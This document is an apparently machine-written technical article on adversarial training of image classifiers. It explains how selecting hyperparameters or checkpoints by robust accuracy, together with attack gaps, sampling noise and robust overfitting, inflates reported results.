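# Choosing Hyperparameters by Adversarial Accuracy: Selection Effects in Adversarial Training and How to Guard Against Them

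## Adversarial training, the attacks that score it, and the settings that get tuned

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. At every training step, the developer runs an attack that changes each input slightly in whatever way most increases the model's error, then trains the model to classify the changed inputs correctly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had yet defeated. However, even the best models still misclassify about a quarter of the attacked images in a simple benchmark.

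In adversarial training, the developer chooses settings such as how heavily to weight robustness in the training loss and when to stop training. Usually the developer trains several models with different settings and keeps the one with the highest accuracy under some attack. How informative that accuracy is depends on what the attack computes and which images the developer tested.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

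An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the model gets right, and that the model nonetheless gets wrong. "Slightly" needs a definition, and the threat model supplies it: the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. In Croce and Hein's notation, a classifier computes a score $g_k$ for each class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score. If it correctly assigns image $x$ to class $c$, then an adversarial example for $x$ is any valid image $z$ with

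$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon.$$

The usual distance $d$ is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, meaning the largest change to any single pixel value. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the attacker may change all the colour values in an image at once, each by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. This is the standard threat model for CIFAR-10, the field's main test bed, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under a stated attack, and clean accuracy is the share without an attack.

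The objective behind most adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $L$ for the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), $\mathcal{D}$ for the source of images $x$ with labels $y$, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes $\delta$. Then training should solve

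$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change to an image that most increases the loss for the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss small even under that change. Solving the inner problem exactly would provide a guarantee, because if the worst-case loss is small, no allowed change fools the model. But the loss is a function of about three thousand pixel values and has many local maxima, so nobody can maximise it exactly for a network of useful size. Developers instead use the change that a fast attack finds in a few steps.

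### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the cheapest such attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss, and moves every one of them the full permitted distance:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels within the allowed distance, this would be the best possible attack. Real networks bend, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

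$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ puts the image back inside the threat model after every step. For the $\ell_\infty$ distance, this means clipping each pixel's total change to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. PGD normally starts from a random point near the original image, and it can be repeated from several starts, keeping the worst result. "PGD-10" means PGD with ten steps.

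Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD-7 and then scored the same network under several attacks. It classified 87.3% of images correctly when they were clean, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The 10.3-point gap between FGSM and PGD-20 comes entirely from the choice of attack.

### Why a score is only an upper bound

When an attack succeeds on an image, it has produced an adversarial example, and the matter is closed for that image. When it fails, there may be no adversarial example, or there may be one that the attack missed. Robust accuracy counts all the failures as the model's successes, so on any given set of images

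$$\text{true worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under the attack}.$$

The difference between the two is the attack gap. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described the same asymmetry from the defender's side in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defender has to show that no attack can work, because one working attack refutes the defence.

The gap can be large. Mądry and colleagues pointed to an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, measured using FGSM alone on images with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier could have a true adversarial accuracy of 70% at that $\varepsilon$.

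Occasionally a proof gives a lower bound on a network's true adversarial accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists a CIFAR-10 network with a mathematical certificate that 32.24% of the test images are safe. The strongest attack so far leaves its accuracy at 32.64%, so the attack gap is at most 0.4 percentage points. But that network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and competitive models have no such certificates at useful levels of accuracy.

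### AutoAttack

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, so Croce and Hein built a strong standard one, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance and counts an image as robustly classified only if all four fail on it.

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. This removes the step size as something an evaluator can get wrong.
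- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a different loss, nine times, each time pushing the image towards a different wrong class. (The reason for the different loss follows shortly.)
- **Targeted FAB** searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, where the two PGD variants look for the highest loss within a fixed distance.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients at all. It makes random changes to the image, looks at the model's output scores, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

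The second loss exists because cross-entropy has a blind spot. Multiply all of a network's output scores (its logits, $z_i$) by a thousand and every decision stays the same, but the network now looks so certain that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's "difference of logits ratio" divides the scale out:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

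where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits (the targeted version changes the formula slightly). On one of the networks they tested, APGD-CE left 79.67% robust accuracy and the targeted DLR attack left 41.16%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than ten points for 13. Combining the four attacks helps because they fail on different models. On a network with an unusual activation function, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% and the four together to 18.50%. Even 18.50% was too high, and RobustBench now lists the same network at 7.40%, after Square Attack was restarted 30 times. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defences.

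### Gradient masking

FAB's failure there and the vanishing cross-entropy gradient both suggest gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but gradient-based attacks miss them because the model's gradients are a poor guide to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Some of these defences put a non-differentiable operation in front of the classifier. To attack those, the researchers ran the model normally in the forward direction and replaced the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Other defences used randomness, or chains of computation so long that gradients vanished or exploded.

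Nobody has to intend any of this. Ordinary training can arrive at weights whose loss surface is too jagged for PGD to climb, which is why masking matters to somebody who is only tuning a learning rate. Athalye and colleagues listed some symptoms:

- one-step attacks beat many-step attacks;
- attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks with it;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
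- a larger $\varepsilon$ does not help the attacker, or an unlimited one still leaves some images standing.

They warned that the list may not catch every case, and the symptoms can conflict for a single model. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with a random internal state, under a version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models. Square Attack left accuracy at 81.81%, which is higher, as expected for an attack with less access to the model. Yet PGD examples made on a completely different network and then applied to this one lowered accuracy to 70.59%. An attack with full access to the model should have done at least that well, so the reported 76.63% is at least six points too high. The paper acknowledges that stronger attacks may lower accuracy further.

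The standard RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 excludes such randomised models. Its top entry, a very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. A modified version of this network, called MeanSparse, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists it as the most robust model. RobustBench ranks it second because PGD with a smooth approximation in the backward pass lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

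### The TRADES loss and its weight

Many current methods start from TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from a simple piece of bookkeeping. A model fails on an attacked image for one of two reasons: it was wrong about the clean image already, or it was right but the image lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, so that an allowed change can carry it across. Hence

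$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss. In the form for many classes that Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, use, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big) \Big].$$

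CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predicted probabilities shift when the attacker changes the image. The loss weight $\beta$ (Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$) sets how much the KL term counts.

The label $y$ appears only in the first term, so a model that gives the same answer to every image minimizes the second. Raising $\beta$ therefore pushes the decision boundary away from the data and somewhat lowers clean accuracy. Robust accuracy improves as long as the images that now withstand the attack outnumber those the model now misclassifies even without one.

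Zhang and colleagues have a toy example that shows both extremes. The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label flips every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows every flip has no natural error, but every point is within reach of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, attacked or not. As $\beta$ goes to zero TRADES tends to the first classifier, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it tends to the second. Useful values lie somewhere in between, and the theory does not supply the number for a given dataset. People find it by trying a few. (Adversarial distillation, where a small model learns from a larger robust one, has weights of the same kind.)

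### The other settings, and how people search them

Besides $\beta$, a developer normally has to fix:

- the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, and the schedule on which it falls during training;
- weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero;
- the batch size, or number of images per update;
- the number and size of steps in the training attack. Each step costs about as much as an ordinary training update, so training against PGD-7 takes roughly eight times as long as normal training;
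- the stopping time.

The last of these, when to stop training, can have a large effect on robust error. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD and measured its error under PGD-10 throughout. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Just by stopping at the right time, plain PGD training matched the published robust error of TRADES, 43.4%, which people had regarded as a substantial advance over it.

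To avoid misleading themselves when they choose settings, developers split the data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set. They use the validation set, which consists of images held back from training, to rank the candidates, meaning all the trained models under comparison. The test set should stay untouched until one candidate remains. The most common way to generate candidates is grid search, in which developers list a few values for each setting, train a model for every combination, and score them all.

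Even a small hyperparameter search can produce thousands of candidates. Li and colleagues considered three values of $\beta$ (1, 3 and 6), three batch sizes and three learning rates. A full grid of these settings would take 27 training runs. If each run lasts 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and the developer saves a checkpoint of the weights after every epoch, there are 2,700 candidates to rank.

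Researchers avoid running AutoAttack on as many as 2,700 networks because it takes so much computation. An image that the network still classifies correctly at the end has gone through 1,900 iterations of the three gradient-based attacks and 5,000 queries of Square Attack, compared with ten steps for PGD-10. Researchers therefore usually choose a candidate by its score against a fast selection attack, then report its score against a stronger final attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) follows what is now a common protocol, running PGD-10 on validation images after every epoch to pick the checkpoint, then AutoAttack and a second strong attack on the full test set.

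### Three things called overfitting

The word "overfitting" covers several different failures here, and authors do not always specify which one they mean.

Rice and colleagues measured robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images past a certain point in training but falls on new ones. They found it on every dataset they tried, under both distance measures. Robust error rose by 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 22.8 on ImageNet, where they used a perturbation limit of 4/255. This surprised people because longer training usually helps ordinary deep networks or at least does no harm. The remedy is to stop training early, at a point that can be chosen using held-out images.

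A developer can also overfit to the test images without training on them, by using them to choose between models. When 2,700 candidates are scored on one fixed set of images, the highest score reflects partly the quality of the model and partly how well it happened to suit those images. Rice and colleagues' 43.2% is open to this objection because it is the lowest error they saw on the test set at any point in training, although luck of that sort can hardly account for a difference of eight points. A stronger attack does not solve this problem if the developer again picks the winner on the same images.

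A network can also overfit to one attack. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large $\varepsilon$ learned to resist the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, but had no robustness against PGD. (When this happens abruptly during training, it is called catastrophic overfitting.) Selection can introduce the same problem. If candidates are ranked by PGD-10 accuracy, one that masks its gradients from PGD-10 has an advantage over one that does not. Testing on new images would not expose this, because PGD-10 fails on those as well, but running a different attack on the original images might.

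## How picking the best score inflates the result

Suppose a developer trains 25 networks with different settings, scores them all under PGD-10 and keeps the one with the highest robust accuracy, 53%. That number is probably too high, even if the developer made no mistakes, because a network is more likely to be chosen if it was lucky with the test images or if PGD-10 is especially weak against it. Writing the score as a sum shows how much each effect contributes.

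### The parts of a measured score

For a candidate $h$ and an attack $a$, the measured robust accuracy is

$$S(h,a) = R(h) + g(h,a) + u(h).$$

$R(h)$ is the true worst-case accuracy, the share of all images from the same source that the network would classify correctly under every allowed change. The attack gap $g(h,a)$ is never negative. The sampling noise $u(h)$ comes from using a limited number of test images. It can be positive or negative and averages zero over many random test sets.

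Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, formally defined the gap in terms of loss rather than accuracy and called it the model's "obscurity" to the attack. They pointed out that in ordinary machine learning, the loss on clean test images is an unbiased estimate of the true loss, so its errors average out, but the loss under a particular attack is too low on average.

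Now compare two candidates. A beats B when

$$R(A) + g(A) + u(A) \;>\; R(B) + g(B) + u(B).$$

A point of attack gap $g$ or luck $u$ raises the score as much as a point of robustness. If A and B are equally robust, the one with the larger $g + u$ wins. If B is slightly less robust, it still wins when its $g + u$ exceeds A's by more than the difference in robustness. Averaged over many such comparisons, the winners are more robust than a typical candidate, but they also have larger attack gaps and better luck. The developer sees only the total score. Selection bias is the extra inflation from choosing the highest score, beyond the attack gap of a typical candidate.

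### Sampling noise for one candidate

Give each test image a 1 if the network classifies it correctly under the attack and a 0 if not. If the chance of a 1 is $p$ (which equals $R + g$), the variance of one image's result is $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent images add up, so the number of correct images out of $n$ has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the count by $n$ to get an accuracy divides the variance by $n^2$, and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

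$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images and 1.6 points for 1,000 images. It changes slowly with $p$. At 73% accuracy, about the best on RobustBench, it is still 0.44 points for 10,000 images.

For a single network chosen in advance, the measured adversarial accuracy is as likely to be too low as too high. The upward bias appears only when someone picks the network with the highest score.

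### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the effect for people who estimate the value of several options, such as different ways to develop an oil field, and choose the one with the highest estimate. They showed that even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in two lines. Write $V_i$ for the estimates and $\mu_i$ for the true values. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is really best. Then

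$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i'} - \mu_{i'},$$

because $V_{i^*}$ is at least $V_{i'}$ and $\mu_{i^*}$ is at most $\mu_{i'}$. The right-hand side averages zero, since which option is really best does not depend on anybody's estimates. So the left-hand side, the overestimate for the chosen option, averages zero or more.

The size of the overestimate is easiest to work out when all the candidates are equally good, have the same gap and have independent noise. Then the winner is simply the luckiest. If the noise is roughly normal, the average inflation is $e_k \sigma$, where $e_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The chance that all $k$ draws fall below some value $v$ is the chance for one draw raised to the power $k$, so the maximum drifts upwards as $k$ grows, though more and more slowly. There is no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian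 Expected Maximum* has a table of values computed numerically: 1.54 for 10 draws, 1.97 for 25 and 2.51 for 100. (People often use $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$ instead. This is only an upper bound and gives 2.15 for 10 draws, which is far too much.)

With 25 equally good candidates and 10,000 images, the winner's score is about $1.97 \times 0.5 \approx 1.0$ point too high, and with 1,000 images it is 3.1 points too high. For comparison, the top two networks on RobustBench are 0.6 points apart.

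### Why shared test images help

This calculation is too pessimistic, because the developer normally scores every candidate on the same images. Some images are hard for nearly any network, and a test set with unusually many of them lowers all the scores together. To account for this, split the noise into a part $c$ that all candidates share and a part $w(h)$ that belongs to each one:

$$u(h) = c + w(h).$$

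The shared part does not affect who wins, and on a fresh test set it averages zero, so it adds nothing to the average inflation. If the noise of any two candidates has correlation $\rho$, the individual part has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The inflation becomes

$$e_k \, \sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 0.8$ the square root is 0.45, so sharing the images removes more than half of the inflation. The table shows the inflation in percentage points for equally good candidates with about 50% accuracy.

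| Candidates | 10,000 images, independent noise | 10,000 images, ρ = 0.8 | 1,000 images, independent noise | 1,000 images, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

A developer can estimate $\rho$ from the results on individual images. Let $d$ be the share of images that exactly one of two candidates gets right. If both have accuracy $p$, then $\rho = 1 - d/\big(2p(1-p)\big)$. At 50% accuracy, $\rho$ is 0.8 when exactly one candidate is right on 10% of the images.

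*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) provides data for estimating $\rho$ in practice. It compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet and found that two of them were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been 62%, which gives a $\rho$ of about 0.6. Networks from the paper's random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10 also agreed much more than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. These were ordinary networks on clean images, so the correlation between adversarially trained networks under attack could be higher or lower.

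For the 2,700 checkpoints in the earlier example, $e_k$ would be about 3.5. Even with independent noise, this would inflate the best score on 10,000 images by less than two points, much less than the eight-point difference between Rice and colleagues' best and last checkpoints. All of this assumes that the developer fixed the list of candidates before looking at any scores. Mania and colleagues explain that a developer who keeps using the scores to decide what to try next can in theory produce a much larger bias.

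### When the candidates really differ

Inflation is greatest when the candidates are equally good. If one is clearly better than the others, it wins nearly every time regardless of noise, so the noise in its winning scores averages close to zero.

Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. Their corrected figures, in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, show that the inflation shrinks more slowly with spacing than they first reported. When the true values are equal, the inflation is 0.85 standard errors. With one standard error between neighbouring options, it is still 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. With three standard errors between them, the inflation is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. On 10,000 images with independent noise, a spacing of one standard error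 would mean true accuracies of, for example, 49.5%, 50% and 50.5%. People tuning a loss weight are often looking for differences of that size.

An inflated score and a bad choice are different problems. If the candidates are all equally good, the winner's score is inflated, but the developer loses nothing by choosing it. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separated the two problems in a large set of published tuning runs for ordinary, non-adversarial models. In about 60% of runs, the final choice was at least as good on new data as every setting that had earlier held the best score in the same search. In about 10%, it was worse than the default or the first setting tried.

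We have to look outside image classification for a direct test of this arithmetic. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. They also scored the versions on 600 other questions, and predicted the inflation with a model like the one above, including the split into shared and individual noise. For choices made in the first round, the measured gain was on average 9.1 points too high with 16 questions and 3.2 with 64. The predictions were 9.0 and 3.8, though they were off by several points in individual experiments. Loops that kept reusing the same questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 with 256.

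Scoring the winner again on images that weren't used to choose it removes this kind of bias completely. When there are no such images, a statistical correction can help. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a method for drawing valid conclusions about a winner from the same data used to select it, whatever the correlation between candidates.

### The attack gap does not average out

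In an invented example that ignores noise, candidate A has a true worst-case accuracy of 50% and an attack gap of 2 points, so it scores 52%. Candidate B has a true accuracy of 47% and a gap of 6 points, so it scores 53%. The developer keeps B and reports a one-point improvement, but B's true accuracy is three points lower than A's and six points lower than reported.

More test images make this mistake more likely. Suppose the results of A and B differ on 10% of images. With 1,000 images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about one point, so B scores higher roughly 84% of the time and A sometimes scores higher by luck. With 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.3 points and B scores higher 99.9% of the time, so a new test set of that size would almost certainly favor B too.

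The gap distorts selection only because it differs between candidates. If the attack overstated every network's accuracy by exactly four points, the ranking would still be correct. The size of the distortion depends on how much the gap varies between candidates compared with how much their true robustness varies.

This can be made more precise. If robustness, gap and individual noise vary independently between candidates and are roughly normal, with standard deviations $s_R$, $s_g$ and $s_w$, then the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is $e_k s$, where $s^2 = s_R^2 + s_g^2 + s_w^2$. The lead divides between the three in proportion to their variances. (Hu and Tang derive this for true quality and noise; the gap enters the formula in the same way.) The gap's contribution, for example, is

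$$e_k \, \frac{s_g^2}{s}.$$

Suppose there are 25 candidates, robustness and attack gap each have a standard deviation of one point across them, and $\rho$ is 0.8. With 1,000 images, the winner scores on average 3.1 points above a typical candidate, of which 1.2 points come from robustness, 1.2 from the attack gap and 0.6 from luck. With 10,000 images, luck contributes less than 0.1 points, while robustness and the gap contribute 1.4 each. The gap's contribution rises slightly because, with less noise, the gap has more influence on which candidate wins. Adding candidates increases both the gain in robustness and the inflation from the gap and luck.

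Real gaps are probably less regular than this. They cannot go below zero, but the gap can be very large for a network that masks its gradients, as later measurements in actual tuning runs show. If one candidate in a grid has a gap of 20 points and the other 24 have gaps near two, picking the best score will usually select the candidate with the 20-point gap.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an analogous example outside machine-learning security. An analyst fits a model that predicts outcomes from treatments and picks the treatment with the highest predicted outcome. The model is very accurate on the historical data, and the analyst uses sample splitting, which keeps the data for choosing separate from the data for evaluating. Yet the chosen treatment is worthless, because the model is wrong about exactly that treatment. Choosing hyperparameters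 by adversarial accuracy carries a similar risk, because a search for the highest score tends to select whatever the scoring method gets most wrong, and the scoring method in this case is the attack.

A stronger final attack can correct B's reported accuracy. It cannot bring back A if the developer has already thrown A away.

### Selection bias does not cancel between methods

When two research groups both report the best of their candidates, the inflation can differ between them and make the comparison unfair. Cawley and Talbot (2010) found this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They mainly used kernel ridge regression, a type of classifier small enough that they could repeat the entire process of tuning and testing many times.

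First they showed that tuning can overfit in the same way as training. They generated 1,000 small datasets from a known source and tuned the settings on each, step by step, to minimise the cross-validation error. (Cross-validation trains on part of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats with a different part held out each time.) On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout, while the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

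They also compared a simple version of the classifier, which has one scale setting for all input features, with a flexible version that has a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can copy the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. In practice it had significantly higher test error on most of 13 benchmark datasets, because its extra settings gave the tuning more opportunities to fit noise. On a heart disease dataset, its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version, even though it scored better on the criterion used for tuning.

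Cawley and Talbot then examined how people report results. One practice was to tune the settings once on all the data, then run cross-validation with those settings fixed. On all 13 benchmarks, this gave a lower error estimate than retuning in every round. On a breast cancer dataset, the bias was 1.2 points, while three types of classifier had differed by only 0.2 points in an unbiased comparison. Another common shortcut was to tune on five versions of the data and use the median settings everywhere. This favored the noisiest tuning procedures most, so it was unreliable even for ranking methods that had all been tuned this way.

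In adversarial training, the same selection protocol gives a larger false gain to a method that has more settings to tune or whose attack gap varies more between settings. Differences between the methods' search grids can add to the problem.

Cawley and Talbot also argued that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as lack of bias. A criterion that overestimates every setting by the same amount still leads to the right choice, but noise in an unbiased criterion can make the wrong setting score best. That supports using a fast attack to rank candidates, as long as it overestimates robust accuracy by nearly the same amount for all of them.

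### Claims about a model and claims about a method

Whether it is fair to report the best candidate also depends on the claim. Someone deploying a network needs a claim about one set of weights, such as "this network classifies 50% of new images correctly under any allowed change." A researcher usually wants to make a claim about a method, such as "training with this loss gives more robust networks than training with TRADES."

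The difference is clearest with random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, and two runs that differ only in their seed produce networks with somewhat different true robustness. Write

$$R(h) = m + r,$$

where $m$ is the average robustness that the method produces with given settings and $r$ is the effect of the seed. Suppose that $m$ is 50% and that $r$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The most robust of five networks will then have a true accuracy of about 50.6% on average, since $e_5$ is 1.16.

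If the developer finds that network and measures it on new images with a strong attack, 50.6% is a fair estimate of its accuracy, and anyone deploying it can ignore how many others the developer discarded. But 50.6% overstates the accuracy of the method, because the next person to use the method should expect 50%. If the developer trained the baseline only once, two identical methods would appear to differ by 0.6 points. Only new training runs can reveal this error, because the chosen network is better on new images too.

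Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, compared two identical approaches on a standard dataset for finding names in text. The significance test they used is supposed to give a false alarm at most 5% of the time, but it gave one in up to 26% of cases.

Picking the best seed therefore never supports a claim about the training method. Training five networks and keeping the best is itself a method, but to find out how well it works, the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure and give the baseline five attempts as well. For tuning in general, Cawley and Talbot similarly recommend treating the search for settings as part of the method and running it again in every trial. For a grid of 27 adversarial training runs, five trials would take 135 runs. If the claim is only about the winning settings, it is enough to train them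 again with several new seeds, do the same for the baseline, and leave the original winning run out of the average.

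## Choosing the data: validation set or test set

Most people who select by robust accuracy use it to choose a checkpoint. Scoring a network takes a fraction of the time needed to train it, so the developer scores the checkpoint from every epoch and keeps the best. The images used for scoring can come from the validation set or the test set. If they come from the test set, the best checkpoint's score is usually the one published, and it is inflated as described above.

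Because of robust overfitting, the developer cannot avoid the question by simply keeping the last checkpoint.

### Best and last checkpoints

Rice and colleagues measured how much adversarial accuracy is lost by training to the end. Besides CIFAR-10, they used SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). On each dataset they tried two threat models, the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit on the change to each pixel value and a limit on the $\ell_2$ distance, which is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. They used the PGD-10 attack on every dataset except ImageNet, with steps of 2/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 15/255 for $\ell_2$.

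The table gives robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. "Best" is the lowest test error at any epoch, and "last" is the average over the final five epochs.

| Dataset | Distance | Best (%) | Last (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$ | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$ | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
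| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

Clean accuracy would not have helped find the best checkpoint. In the $\ell_\infty$ run on CIFAR-10, clean error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, while robust error rose by eight points. Robust accuracy on the training images does not help either, because it keeps rising.

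The ImageNet figures are rougher than the others. For these, the researchers continued training two published networks. The $\ell_\infty$ network's robust error started at 66.4%, fell to 62.7% and ended at 85.5%, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. Its clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%.

Changing the learning-rate schedule did not remove the need to choose a stopping time. Rice and colleagues tried several schedules that were smoother than the usual one with its sudden drops. All of them led to robust overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse than the usual schedule's. One setup avoided robust overfitting: FGSM training for 50 epochs with a learning rate that rises and then falls. That run ended at 53.2% robust error, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (53.7%). But it worked only with a well-chosen number of epochs,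 so the developer still has to tune that number, and now needs a full training run for each value.

### How early stopping flattered TRADES

Rice and colleagues found that the published robust error of TRADES on CIFAR-10, 43.4%, depended heavily on choosing the checkpoint that did best on the test set. When they ran the public TRADES code to the end, the best checkpoint had 44.1% robust error and the final network had 50.6%. They also trained a network of the same architecture with plain PGD and chose its checkpoint in the same way. Its robust error was 42.3% under the same 20-step attack.

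Their own version of PGD was slightly stronger and gave 45.0% for the best TRADES checkpoint and 43.2% for the best PGD one. The result of a comparison between the two methods therefore depends mostly on when each one stops:

| TRADES checkpoint | PGD checkpoint | TRADES error (%) | PGD error (%) | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Last | 45.0 | 51.4 | TRADES, by 6.4 |
| Best | Best | 45.0 | 43.2 | PGD, by 1.8 |
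| Last | Last | 50.6 | 51.4 | TRADES, by 0.8 |

The second and third rows come from single training runs, so neither is strong evidence about which method is better. The apparent gain of more than six points in the first row comes almost entirely from stopping only one of the methods early. A reader who sees a large gain over an older method should first check whether both methods used the same stopping rule.

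The stopping rule can be hard to spot. The public TRADES code trains for 76 epochs, one epoch past the first drop in the learning rate. In the rerun, the checkpoint just after that drop was the best of all 100. Someone who runs the code unchanged never looks at a test score but still benefits from a stopping time that suits this test set.

### A validation set of 1,000 images

Rice and colleagues tested whether they could choose a good checkpoint without using the test set. They held back 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained a smaller network on the rest. The checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on those 1,000 images had 46.9% robust error on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

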